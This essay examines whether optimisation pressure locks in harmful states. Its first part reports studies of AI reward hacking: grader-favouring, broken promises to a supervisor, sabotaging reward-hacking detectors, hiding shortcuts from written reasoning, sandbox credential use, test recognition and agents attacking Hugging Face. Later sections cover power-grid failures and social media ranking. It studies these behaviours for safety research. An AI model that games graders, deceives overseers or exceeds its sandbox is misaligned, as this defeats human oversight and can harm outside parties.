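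An invented example shows why the variety of training environments could matter. A developer runs 10,000 training attempts, split evenly across the environments. A trick that works in only one environment has a success rate of 1 − e^(−n/1,000) after n attempts there. With two environments, each trick gets 5,000 attempts and succeeds 99% of the time. With 100 environments, each gets 100 attempts and succeeds about 10% of the time. Working out what the grader rewards takes ten times as much practice, but practice in one environment helps in all the others, so this general strategy succeeds 63% of the time however many environments there are. The tricks therefore succeed more often than the general strategy when there are fewer than ten environments, equally often at ten, and less often above ten.

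The example ignores competition between strategies for practice. *Physics of RL*, an earlier and separate toy model, includes this competition. In this toy model, whichever approach the model being trained uses more also improves faster, and what the model learns in one environment carries over more to similar ones. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over. The boundary for taking over is roughly a straight line when the starting probability and the number of environments are both on logarithmic scales, so a given proportional drop in the starting probability can be offset by a fixed proportional increase in the number of environments.

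These results assume that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it transfers between environments at least as well as more direct skills. The post describes several other assumptions as unrealistic, including that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader doesn't help a model that does think about the grader. A reader objected that the post's model also ignores the extra effort of reward-seeking, which may not be worthwhile if thinking about the grader merely comes on top of the skill that each task requires anyway.

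A more basic objection, from another comment, is that arithmetic and following the user's instructions also generalise well, and neither is reward-seeking. Varied training could therefore strengthen the habit of doing what people ask, unless the grader often rewards something else.

Automated scoring makes such conflicts likely. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes sandboxes (isolated test environments) in which a scorer checks only whether an agent completed its task. The scorer therefore rewards completion even when a person would have wanted the agent to stop. Selection can also continue after training, because a customer may give the next job to whichever copy of an agent completed the last one. The customer can apply a better standard than the scorer, but only by noticing how the agent did the job.

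### Measuring the disposition during training

A reward-seeker and a model that shares its developers' aims behave identically when the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark and colleagues distinguish them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences.

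The styles have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between the two copies:

gap = (use of a style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (use of it when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The second authority is needed because a model that learns only that the grader likes double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and use them for the users' sake. This happened in preliminary tests.

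Researchers applied the method to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's advantage over both users and OpenAI's leadership tended to rise over the run, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. Gaps between the other authorities changed much less, so the model was not just becoming more responsive to any preference in the documents.

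Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to complete its task. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

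The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

When it believed that honesty would be rewarded, the late model broke its promise less often than the early one. Training had therefore made its honesty depend more on the grade, but had not made it more dishonest in every situation. Developers can use this to influence the model, but only while it expects someone to grade its honesty. Højmark and colleagues worry about situations where there is no grader, or where the grader can no longer affect any outcome the model pursues.

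To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each version had learned to please. The researchers also tested another version, which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The method therefore responds to known differences, although the invented documents might still favour one authority in ways the researchers didn't notice.

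The o3 results are good evidence that reward-seeking grew during one training run, but much weaker evidence that it lasts, because they all come from stages before safety training.

The growth may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against assuming that reinforcement learning always has this effect. Olmo's training may have been less varied or less intense, or the model may have had a less definite representation of its grader. Less varied training would fit the prediction by van der Weij and colleagues, but testing that explanation would require training otherwise identical models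 on different numbers of environments.

### How cheating can spread to other behaviour

Anthropic's study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025) looked at what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating.

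After the model learned to cheat on the programming tasks, it also behaved worse on unrelated tests. It reasoned about malicious goals and cooperated with people who had harmful aims. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

The study also tested persistence more directly than the o3 experiments did, because the researchers tried to correct the model afterwards. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still behaved badly when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. Someone who tested only conversations would have concluded that the correction had worked.

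Three other measures were effective: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. With this instruction, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

The last result suggests that whether cheating spreads to other behaviour depends largely on whether the cheating was permitted. A model that cheats against people's wishes may learn to disregard those wishes in general. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation prompting as a partial remedy and cite later work in which it still led to undesirable behaviour elsewhere.

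The researchers chose vulnerable environments and gave the model knowledge of how to cheat, so the study doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary training. The wider misbehaviour also differs from reward-seeking, because sabotaging a detector needn't earn the model a higher grade on its task.

Good traits can spread in a similar way. OpenAI reports that mixing a small amount of data on beneficial traits into a realistic reinforcement learning setup made a model more truthful, transparent and open to correction. The model also improved on dozens of independent evaluations, including tests of reward hacking and deception, and was harder to steer towards harm. The improvements extended to seemingly unrelated behaviour even when the researchers restricted the training to one domain.

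If both good and bad traits spread and resist disturbance, the order in which a model acquires them could matter a lot. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores how a model's properties before heavy reinforcement learning affect the result. One of its main ideas is "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which behaviour that is already common receives more reinforcement. In terms of basins of attraction, earlier training would help determine which basin the model starts in. This is a reason to build good dispositions early, but it also means a bad start could be hard to correct later.

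### Removing the trait or hiding it

Developers usually deal with a flawed proxy by adding training cases in which the proxy and the true goal differ. Højmark and colleagues doubt this is enough to remove reward-seeking. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants in the new cases scores as well as a model that shares the developers' aims. In the replicator equation, r₁ and r₀ are then equal, so p stops changing.

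Persistence of this kind is weaker than an attractor state, which a system tends to return to after being disturbed. A developer could reduce reward-seeking by some method other than the grade, and ordinary training would not tend to restore it.

Højmark and colleagues cite one result that suggests stronger training pressure towards reward-seeking. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, internal activity connected with reasoning about graders grew during training. When researchers steered the model against its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. If the model gets less reward without this representation, further training in the same environments should tend to restore it. A direct test would be to suppress the representation, resume training without the suppression, and see whether the old behaviour returned.

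Training meant to correct reward-seeking can also fail by hiding the evidence of it. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which safety training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. The model probably learns what graders want in the training situations and changes little elsewhere.

Google reported a clear example in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model mentioned in its reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the written reasoning would have overestimated the improvement.

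Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. The penalty made the shortcuts harder to see, which weakened oversight, one of the main restoring forces. But developers can avoid the mistake that caused this, so the episode is not evidence that shortcuts resist every kind of correction.

Comparisons between Anthropic's models provide some of the best evidence against lasting harm. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model. We wouldn't expect such a large fall if stronger models inevitably became more prone to this behaviour.

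However, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in one test. A reward-seeker that suspects a test has a reason to behave well, so the fall could partly reflect better recognition of tests. The suspicion alone doesn't prove this, since a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour.

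The comparison also covers two releases rather than one model before and after a correction, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic removed the behaviour or prevented it from developing in the newer model. Either would be an improvement for users, but the difference matters for persistence because a developer who can start again from an earlier version doesn't need to repair every model that goes wrong.

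### Whether many agents fail in the same way

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research that focused on 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had communicated with each other. According to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, 700 of them later took part in the attack.

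METR found that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, which is close to reward-seeking. The incident is stronger evidence of harm than the benchmark results because the agents attacked an outside organisation.

The incident is weaker evidence that the agents were all drawn to the same course independently. They could influence each other, so 700 participants don't represent 700 separate decisions. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to participate, according to a passage quoted in comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. Agents with the same training may share a disposition, and communication may then turn a few bad decisions into many. Either process could produce convergence. Retraining would address the shared disposition, while better isolation would limit the spread of bad decisions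 between agents.

METR wants AI companies to log incidents of AI misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in more depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigations would focus on which motives led to the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced those motives. METR has also documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, so a single company's training methods are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

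Other research casts doubt on whether capable models fail consistently enough for "attractor" to be a useful description. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides a model's errors into *bias*, the part that stays the same across repeated attempts, and *variance*, the part that changes, and defines *incoherence* as the fraction of error due to variance.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 0. A model that always answers 3 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 3 half the time and −3 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is right, so all of its error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1. The first model might be pursuing the wrong target, while the second is merely unreliable.

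Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and taking actions, across the tasks and frontier models they tested. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

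This is a serious objection to the idea that greater capability automatically produces steady pursuit of a harmful goal, but it doesn't rule out reward-seeking. A model that consistently pursues a high grade might try a different exploit each time, so its answers would vary, and the study's method can't always distinguish this from the lack of a consistent goal. Incoherent failures can also be catastrophic if a model controls something dangerous, but they wouldn't sustain themselves as the claim requires.

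### Whether "attractor" is more than a label

Reward-seeking is an attractor state of training only if models that start with a little of it tend to acquire more, and models that lose a little tend to regain it. The o3 run is evidence for the first condition, but the Olmo result suggests that it doesn't always hold. The effect of steering Fable 5 makes the second condition plausible for a model that stays in the same environments with the same grader. It is therefore a reasonable hypothesis that reward-seeking is an attractor in some training runs, but the evidence doesn't support that claim about trained models in general.

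Even if the hypothesis is correct, the state that training leads models to might be broader than reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least about as plausible as a desire for reward itself, and carry different risks. If training selects only for high scores, it could lead models to any of the motivations that produce them, and a developer who removed one might get another.

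The strongest form of persistence would be a disposition that remained after developers had fixed the grader and stopped rewarding it. In Anthropic's 2025 study, some bad behaviour survived ordinary safety training, but more varied safety training was effective. We would need to see the disposition survive the more varied training too, in tests that the model couldn't distinguish from real use, before concluding that it was locked in. Such tests are becoming harder to design as models get better at recognising when they are being tested.

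## Why efficient engineered systems can suffer rare, very large failures

In the AI experiments, harm came from a gap between the score and the true goal. Engineered systems such as power grids can fail on a large scale without such a gap, because the design with the best average result may also allow a rare disaster. Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* proposed a model of such failures in the late 1990s. The name, often shortened to HOT, refers to systems that people or natural selection have tuned to tolerate common disturbances.

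### A forest planted for yield

In the model, a forester plants trees on a square grid and leaves some squares empty as firebreaks. A single spark then lands on the grid, with a known probability for each square. If it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to that one through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees afterwards.

A forester who plants at random on a grid gets the highest yield with trees on about 59% of the squares. Above that density, most of the trees join into one cluster that spans the grid, so one spark can destroy much of the forest. Carlson and Doyle instead added trees one at a time, always on the square that gave the highest expected yield. This produced yields above 0.9 on a 32-by-32 grid. The resulting forest had many small patches where sparks were likely and a few large patches where sparks were rare.

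The optimised forest also has much smaller fires on average than the random one, even though it has more trees. Optimisation therefore makes the forest safer against the sparks the forester planned for, but more fragile in other ways. One tree in the wrong square can let a fire cross a firebreak. If the forester plans for sparks that follow a bell curve but they fall evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones. In a random forest, where the sparks tend to fall makes no difference.

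Carlson and Doyle say the model does not realistically describe any specific system, including a forest. But they suggest that power grids, computer networks and living organisms have the same combination of robustness and fragility.

### Why very large fires are not very rare

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved a continuous version of the model. The forest has a total area of 1 and d dimensions (two for a real forest). If p(r) is the density of sparks at point r, and s(r) is the area of the patch around that point, the average yield is

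Y = 1 − ∫p(r)s(r)dr − agd∫s(r)^(−1/d)dr

The first integral is the average area burned. The second is the area lost to firebreaks, where a is the cost per unit of length and g is a factor of about 1 that depends on the shape of the patches. Smaller patches reduce the damage from fire but need more firebreaks. The best compromise is

s(r) = [ag/p(r)]^(d/(d+1))

In two dimensions the exponent is 2/3, so a place where sparks are 1,000 times rarer gets patches 100 times larger.

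Suppose ag is 0.0001, and one half of the forest gets 1,000 times as many sparks as the other. The best patches cover about 0.14% of the forest each in the half with more sparks and 14% each in the other. On average, fire and firebreaks together remove 0.45% of the forest, compared with 0.65% for the best design with equal patches everywhere. This specialised design therefore yields a fifth of a percentage point more, but it relies on the sparks continuing to fall in the same places. If the two halves swap spark rates, perhaps because a campsite moves, its average fire grows from 0.15% of the forest to nearly 14%. With equal patches, the average fire stays at 0.2%.

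The distribution of fire sizes follows from the rule for patch sizes. In two dimensions, the spark density in a patch of size s is proportional to s^(−3/2). If sparks follow a bell curve, the chance that one lands where the spark density is no higher than at a given point is proportional to the density at that point. The chance of a fire of size s or larger is therefore also proportional to s^(−3/2). This is a heavy tail, although the bell curve has a light one, and it makes fires 100 times larger only 1,000 times rarer.

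More generally, the probability density of fire sizes is proportional to s^−(2+1/d), and the chance of a fire of at least size s is proportional to s^−(1+1/d). Newman and colleagues show that this holds for many spark distributions, sometimes with a small logarithmic correction. Their simulations in one and two dimensions agreed well with the formula.

### What it costs to avoid the largest fires

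A forester who maximises average yield is *risk-neutral*, which means that one fire burning half the forest counts the same as fifty fires burning 1% each. Few owners would feel that way about their only forest. Newman and colleagues therefore tried a different objective, in which the forester maximises the average of

u(s) = (1 − s)^α/α

Setting α = 1 gives the original problem, and lower values give more weight to large losses. At α = −3, for example, a fire that burns 90% of the forest counts about 2,700 times as much as one that burns 10%, compared with nine times as much at α = 1. Newman and colleagues call the result "constrained optimization with limited deviations", or COLD.

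The COLD forester uses a larger share of the firebreaks to divide up areas where fires rarely start. Small fires follow the same power law as before, but large ones become much rarer, and for α below 0 the probability of a fire falls to zero as its size approaches that of the whole forest. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, the mean yield was 0.904 for the risk-neutral design, 0.900 for α = −3 and 0.888 for α = −5.

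The COLD forester optimises just as hard as the risk-neutral one, so the very large fires come from the risk-neutral objective rather than from optimisation itself. This is a strong counterexample to the claim that more optimisation must lead to more extreme losses. The COLD forester gives up little average yield to reduce the risk of large fires, but this may be particular to the model, and Newman and colleagues say the loss could be much larger in others.

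The COLD design also limits harm less than the burned area suggests, if u really measures how bad a loss is. The forester has made the worst fires rare because they would do so much harm, and the burned area no longer has a heavy tail, but the values of u still do. With α = −3, a loss 100 times worse on this scale is only about 460 times rarer.

### Comparison with real forest fires

Newman and colleagues cite a measured exponent of about −1/2 for real forest fires, compared with −3/2 in the model. Real fires 100 times larger are therefore only about ten times rarer, and they burn about ten times as much land in total. In the model, fires 100 times larger burn only a tenth as much land in total, so the model greatly underestimates the importance of large fires.

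In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle trace the difference to the continuous model's assumption that patch size varies smoothly from point to point, which is reasonable only if firebreaks are plentiful. Another version of HOT sorts events into separate categories, from common to rare, and divides a fixed budget of protection among them. This gives an exponent of −1/d in d dimensions, or −1/2 in two dimensions, which agrees well with data on wildfires and power outages. Manning and colleagues know of no clear case where the continuous model's exponent fits real data.

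This reply preserves the general idea but makes it harder to test. The exponent of −1/d depends on events being spread densely over the range of sizes, which a single optimised system may not produce. Manning and colleagues suggest that real records mix data from many systems, each optimised separately. If HOT can produce several exponents depending on such details, a match with one of them is only modest evidence that optimisation caused the fires.

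### The size and cost of blackouts

Power grids are a better test in one respect, because people design them for efficiency and reliability. *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) collected results from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China. In each case, the frequency of blackouts fell roughly as a power of their size, with density exponents between −1.3 and −2.0. Blackouts above a given size were therefore 4 to 100 times more common than blackouts above 100 times that size, depending on the data and on how the researchers measured size.

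More recent records from local distribution networks also have heavy tails. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025) estimates what outages cost customers at five US utilities. It describes each tail by an index α (unrelated to the forester's α), where the chance of a cost above c is proportional to 1/c^α. The index ranged from 0.73 to 1.47 and was 1 or less at four of the utilities. The mean cost at those four would be infinite if the power law continued forever.

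Real costs are limited because a utility has a finite number of customers to disconnect. Even so, Ahmad and Dobson found that estimating the mean cost of large events would take an impractical amount of data. At four of the utilities, it would take at least 100 times as many events as estimating the average logarithm of the cost with the same accuracy. They conclude that methods which minimise the mean cost of extreme events can be invalid. A risk-neutral grid designer may therefore be unable to work out which design is best on average.

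The evidence that HOT explains these tails is mixed. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (Hartmann, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier test by Stubna and Fowler on blackouts in the western United States. HOT fitted the data closely when they measured blackout size by power lost, but not by the number of customers affected. An explanation based on the best use of limited resources should specify which of these losses the designers were trying to limit.

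### Self-organised criticality and other explanations

The main rival to HOT is *self-organised criticality*, the idea that some systems drift on their own into a state where a small disturbance can set off an event of almost any size. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) illustrates this with a model sandpile. Grains fall one at a time on random squares of a grid. When a square holds four grains, it topples and passes one to each of its four neighbours, which may then topple too. Grains leave the grid only at its edges. Over time the pile reaches a state in which most avalanches are small but a few cross much of the grid.

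In highly optimised tolerance (HOT), large failures result from a design that protects against frequent small losses but leaves the system more vulnerable to rare large ones. The sandpile has no designer, and its large avalanches are small disturbances that happen to spread.

Dobson and colleagues apply the sandpile idea to power grids. When a grid has plenty of spare capacity, blackouts are rare, so growing demand and economic pressure lead operators to use more of that capacity. As lines run closer to their limits, a line that fails is more likely to overload others. Blackouts then become more frequent and prompt upgrades, which restore some of the spare capacity. In a simulated grid, these opposing pressures brought the system close to a critical point, where blackout sizes follow a power law. Measures that prevent small blackouts may therefore eventually increase the risk of large ones.

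The strongest evidence for this account comes from the timing of blackouts. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) found moderate correlations over long periods in 15 years of North American blackouts. The same analysis of a sandpile model gave similar results. But *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) points out that such a resemblance doesn't establish what causes the large blackouts.

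Nesti and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that blackouts vary so much in size because cities do. When line failures split a grid into separate parts, the shortage in each part depends on how many people live there, and the largest city usually dominates the total. For US data, they estimate a tail index of 1.31 for blackouts, measured by customers affected, and 1.37 for city populations. When they simulated light-tailed city sizes instead of heavy-tailed ones, the heavy tail in blackout sizes disappeared too. If they are right, upgrading the network would make very large blackouts only modestly less likely, and money might be better spent on local generation and storage that help people get through them.

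The hazards may also contribute. Ahmad and Dobson (2026), in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages*, counted the outages in each of 558 large events at a utility in the northeastern United States. The tail index was 1.3 overall, but 0.50 for events caused mainly by weather, 1.03 for those caused by trees and 2.51 for the rest. An event 100 times larger was about ten times rarer among weather events, and about 100,000 times rarer among events caused by neither weather nor trees. Violent storms seem a likely reason for the difference, although the weather group had only 29 events. Another possible reason is that, under HOT, designers would spend less on protection against the rarer hazard.

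Different mechanisms may operate in different parts of the same system. Hartmann and colleagues studied failures of individual components, such as generators and transmission lines, in Europe and North America. The timing of the failures was mostly random, with some signs of self-organised criticality over longer periods. Their durations fitted highly optimised tolerance (HOT) better, perhaps because operators prioritise the repairs they need most often. Hartmann and colleagues say nobody yet has a conclusive explanation for the power laws.

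A power law is therefore weak evidence for any one of these mechanisms. Marković and Gros add that some data sets that appear to follow a power law fit other distributions better under stricter tests. Heavy losses in blackouts are well established, but the claim that efficient design causes them is still a hypothesis.

### Shocks that the design leaves out

Newman and colleagues conjecture that a COLD forest would also cope better with design flaws and changes in where sparks fall, because its largest patches are smaller. This is plausible for moderate surprises, but the COLD forester still uses estimated probabilities to place firebreaks, and leaves larger patches where sparks seem less likely.

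Aversion to large losses gives little protection against a danger that the designer wrongly considers almost impossible. For example, the formula for the COLD design, with α = −3 in two dimensions, gives very different patch sizes depending on how rare the forester believes sparks to be. If the patches in one area each cover 1% of the forest, patches in an area where the forester believes sparks are 1,000 times rarer would each cover about 34%, provided the area were large enough to hold them. If the forester believes sparks there are a million times rarer, the patches would each cover about 84%.

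The design would also fail if a shock violated the model's other assumptions. Both versions assume a single spark and firebreaks that always work. If a storm carried burning embers over the firebreaks, the fire could spread from patch to patch, however small the patches were.

Planned defences failed to stop the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. According to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, it was Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first of its kind to involve excessive voltage. Generators with a combined output of about 2,000 megawatts disconnected within 20 seconds. Many had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further and caused more generators to disconnect. Automatic systems cut off some customers, which helps when a grid is short of power but couldn't stop a cascade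 driven by high voltage.

ENTSO-E's panel found no single cause. It identified several factors, including slow manual controls and protection settings on many generators that differed from the requirements or from what the grid needed. These are more like weaknesses in the grid's defences than an unlucky trigger. The blackout doesn't test HOT, because nobody designed the grid by solving a problem like the forester's, but it shows why which shocks designers consider can matter as much as their attitude to risk. The panel recommends updating the automatic defences to deal with rapid changes in voltage.

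### Whether the failure lasts

HOT can produce rare, large losses, but nothing in it makes the failed state persist. The forest model ends after one spark and a harvest, so it can't represent regrowth or permanent ruin. Real power grids usually recover. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the cascade in Spain and Portugal took about 90 seconds, and that restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

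A loss can be permanent if it destroys the means of recovery. Newman and colleagues compare the risk-neutral forester to a gambler who maximises expected winnings. If each bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and otherwise loses it, the gambler maximises expected wealth by betting everything each time. After 20 such bets, the gambler has about a 0.004% chance of having any money left, and without money can't bet again. Applying this to an engineered system would require evidence that a failure could prevent its own repair, for example by disabling everything needed to restart the grid.

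Under self-organised criticality, a grid remains vulnerable to large blackouts even after each one ends. Pressure to use spare capacity gradually pushes the grid towards overload, and blackouts prompt upgrades that relieve it, so the condition in between is an attractor. If city sizes explain the large blackouts instead, the risk could remain high without this cycle, because so many people live in a few large cities.

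## What harder optimisation does to social media and financial markets

The effects of optimisation are easier to study in social media feeds than in power grids, because researchers can switch the optimiser off for some users and leave it on for others. Power grids grow out of decades of separate decisions, so it is hard to say how much of a blackout optimisation caused. In a feed, the optimiser is a ranking algorithm that predicts how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger over each post and puts the highest-scoring posts first. These reactions, known as *engagement*, are a proxy for what the user values. Researchers usually compare the ranked feed with a *chronological* one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows.

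Most of these experiments compare ranking with no ranking. They don't vary how hard a platform optimises, so they can't show whether the damage would grow in proportion to the pressure.

### What engagement ranking selects

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One held the ranking algorithm's first ten tweets, and the other held the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see others like each one. That answer is closer to the true goal than a click is.

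The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD). They were also more partisan and more hostile towards the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.24 SD puts the average ranked tweet above about 59% of the chronological ones. Readers felt 0.17 SD worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

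Users valued engagement-ranked tweets slightly more than chronological ones overall (0.06 SD), but among political tweets they valued the ranked ones less (−0.18 SD). A platform that checked only the overall average would have missed the problem.

Replacing the proxy with users' stated wishes might not solve the problem. Milli and colleagues re-sorted about twenty tweets per user by how much the user wanted to see each one. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, but mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. What readers want for themselves may differ from what would be good for political debate, so our judgement of the feed depends on whose true goal we use.

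These are good measurements of selection, since each user served as their own comparison. They may understate it, because ranking also influences whom people follow and what authors write, so some of its effects have probably reached the chronological feed. But users reported their reactions to each tweet in a single sitting, so the results don't show whether those reactions lasted.

### Switching the ranking off

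*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, which looked for lasting effects during the 2020 US election. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and recruited more than 20,000 users on each platform. For three months, some users kept the ranked feed and others got a chronological one.

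The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on the platforms. On Facebook, it also reduced uncivil content and showed more posts from moderate friends, but it increased political content by 15.2% and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%. Ranking for engagement had evidently been limiting some bad material. Despite these changes, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

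A companion experiment instead tested Facebook feeds without reshared posts, a suspected amplifier. About 23,000 users took part, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). The science news service Scimex reports that removing reshared posts cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Political polarisation again didn't change significantly, although users learned less of the news.

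The simplest reading of the null results is that feed algorithms have little effect on political attitudes over a few months. But the experiments changed only participants' feeds. If ranking encourages politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, both groups in the experiment would still have read them. Milli and colleagues point to this gap in the 2020 evidence. The null results also don't rule out that the algorithm had already changed people's attitudes in a way that switching it off couldn't reverse.

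### Switching it on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* tests that last possibility. In this 2023 experiment, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 US users of X, formerly Twitter, to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter already used the chronological feed, so they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table gives the change among users who switched, in percentage points, relative to similar users who stayed on their old feed.

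| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Does not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Switching the algorithm on moved users 0.12 SD in a conservative direction on a combined index of political attitudes, while switching it off moved them by only 0.02 SD.

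The likely mechanism is that the ranked feed showed more posts by conservative activists and some users began to follow them, so those accounts would then appear in a chronological feed as well. At the end, the chronological feeds of users who had switched to the ranked feed would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched.

This is the best evidence in either setting for persistence in the strong sense, where removing the pressure doesn't restore the old state. But it is indirect, because Gauthier and colleagues didn't turn the algorithmic feed on and then off again for the same people. People who had chosen a chronological feed might react differently from those who hadn't. The asymmetry remained after they adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but differences in personality could still explain part of it.

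The state that persisted wasn't extreme, either. Neither switch had a significant effect on partisanship or *affective polarisation* (hostility towards the opposing party). A modest change in policy opinions is harmful only by a particular political standard, and its direction probably depends on the platform and its owner. Users could also reverse the mechanism by unfollowing the accounts, though those who like what they read have no reason to.

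### Changing how much hostility people see

Changing the right content in a feed can affect polarisation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

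The 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that could rearrange their X feeds as they read. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts down for one group and added more for another, each with its own control group. A week later, participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Seeing less hostile content made participants 2.1 points warmer than their controls, and seeing more made them 2.5 points colder.

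Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of each effect to roughly three years of the historical rise in American polarisation. Participants answered the final survey the day after the experiment ended, so the study doesn't show whether the effects lasted. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

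The effects on emotions faded faster. While reading, participants who saw fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported about 5 points more. By the final survey, neither group's emotions differed significantly from those of its control group.

The experiment shows that hostile posts can change feelings, at least briefly. It is weaker evidence that engagement ranking causes polarisation, because the researchers decided which posts to move. In their data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This is hard to reconcile with the extra hostility that Milli and colleagues found in ranked feeds. The two studies may have defined hostility differently, or the algorithm may have changed between early 2023 and the summer of 2024.

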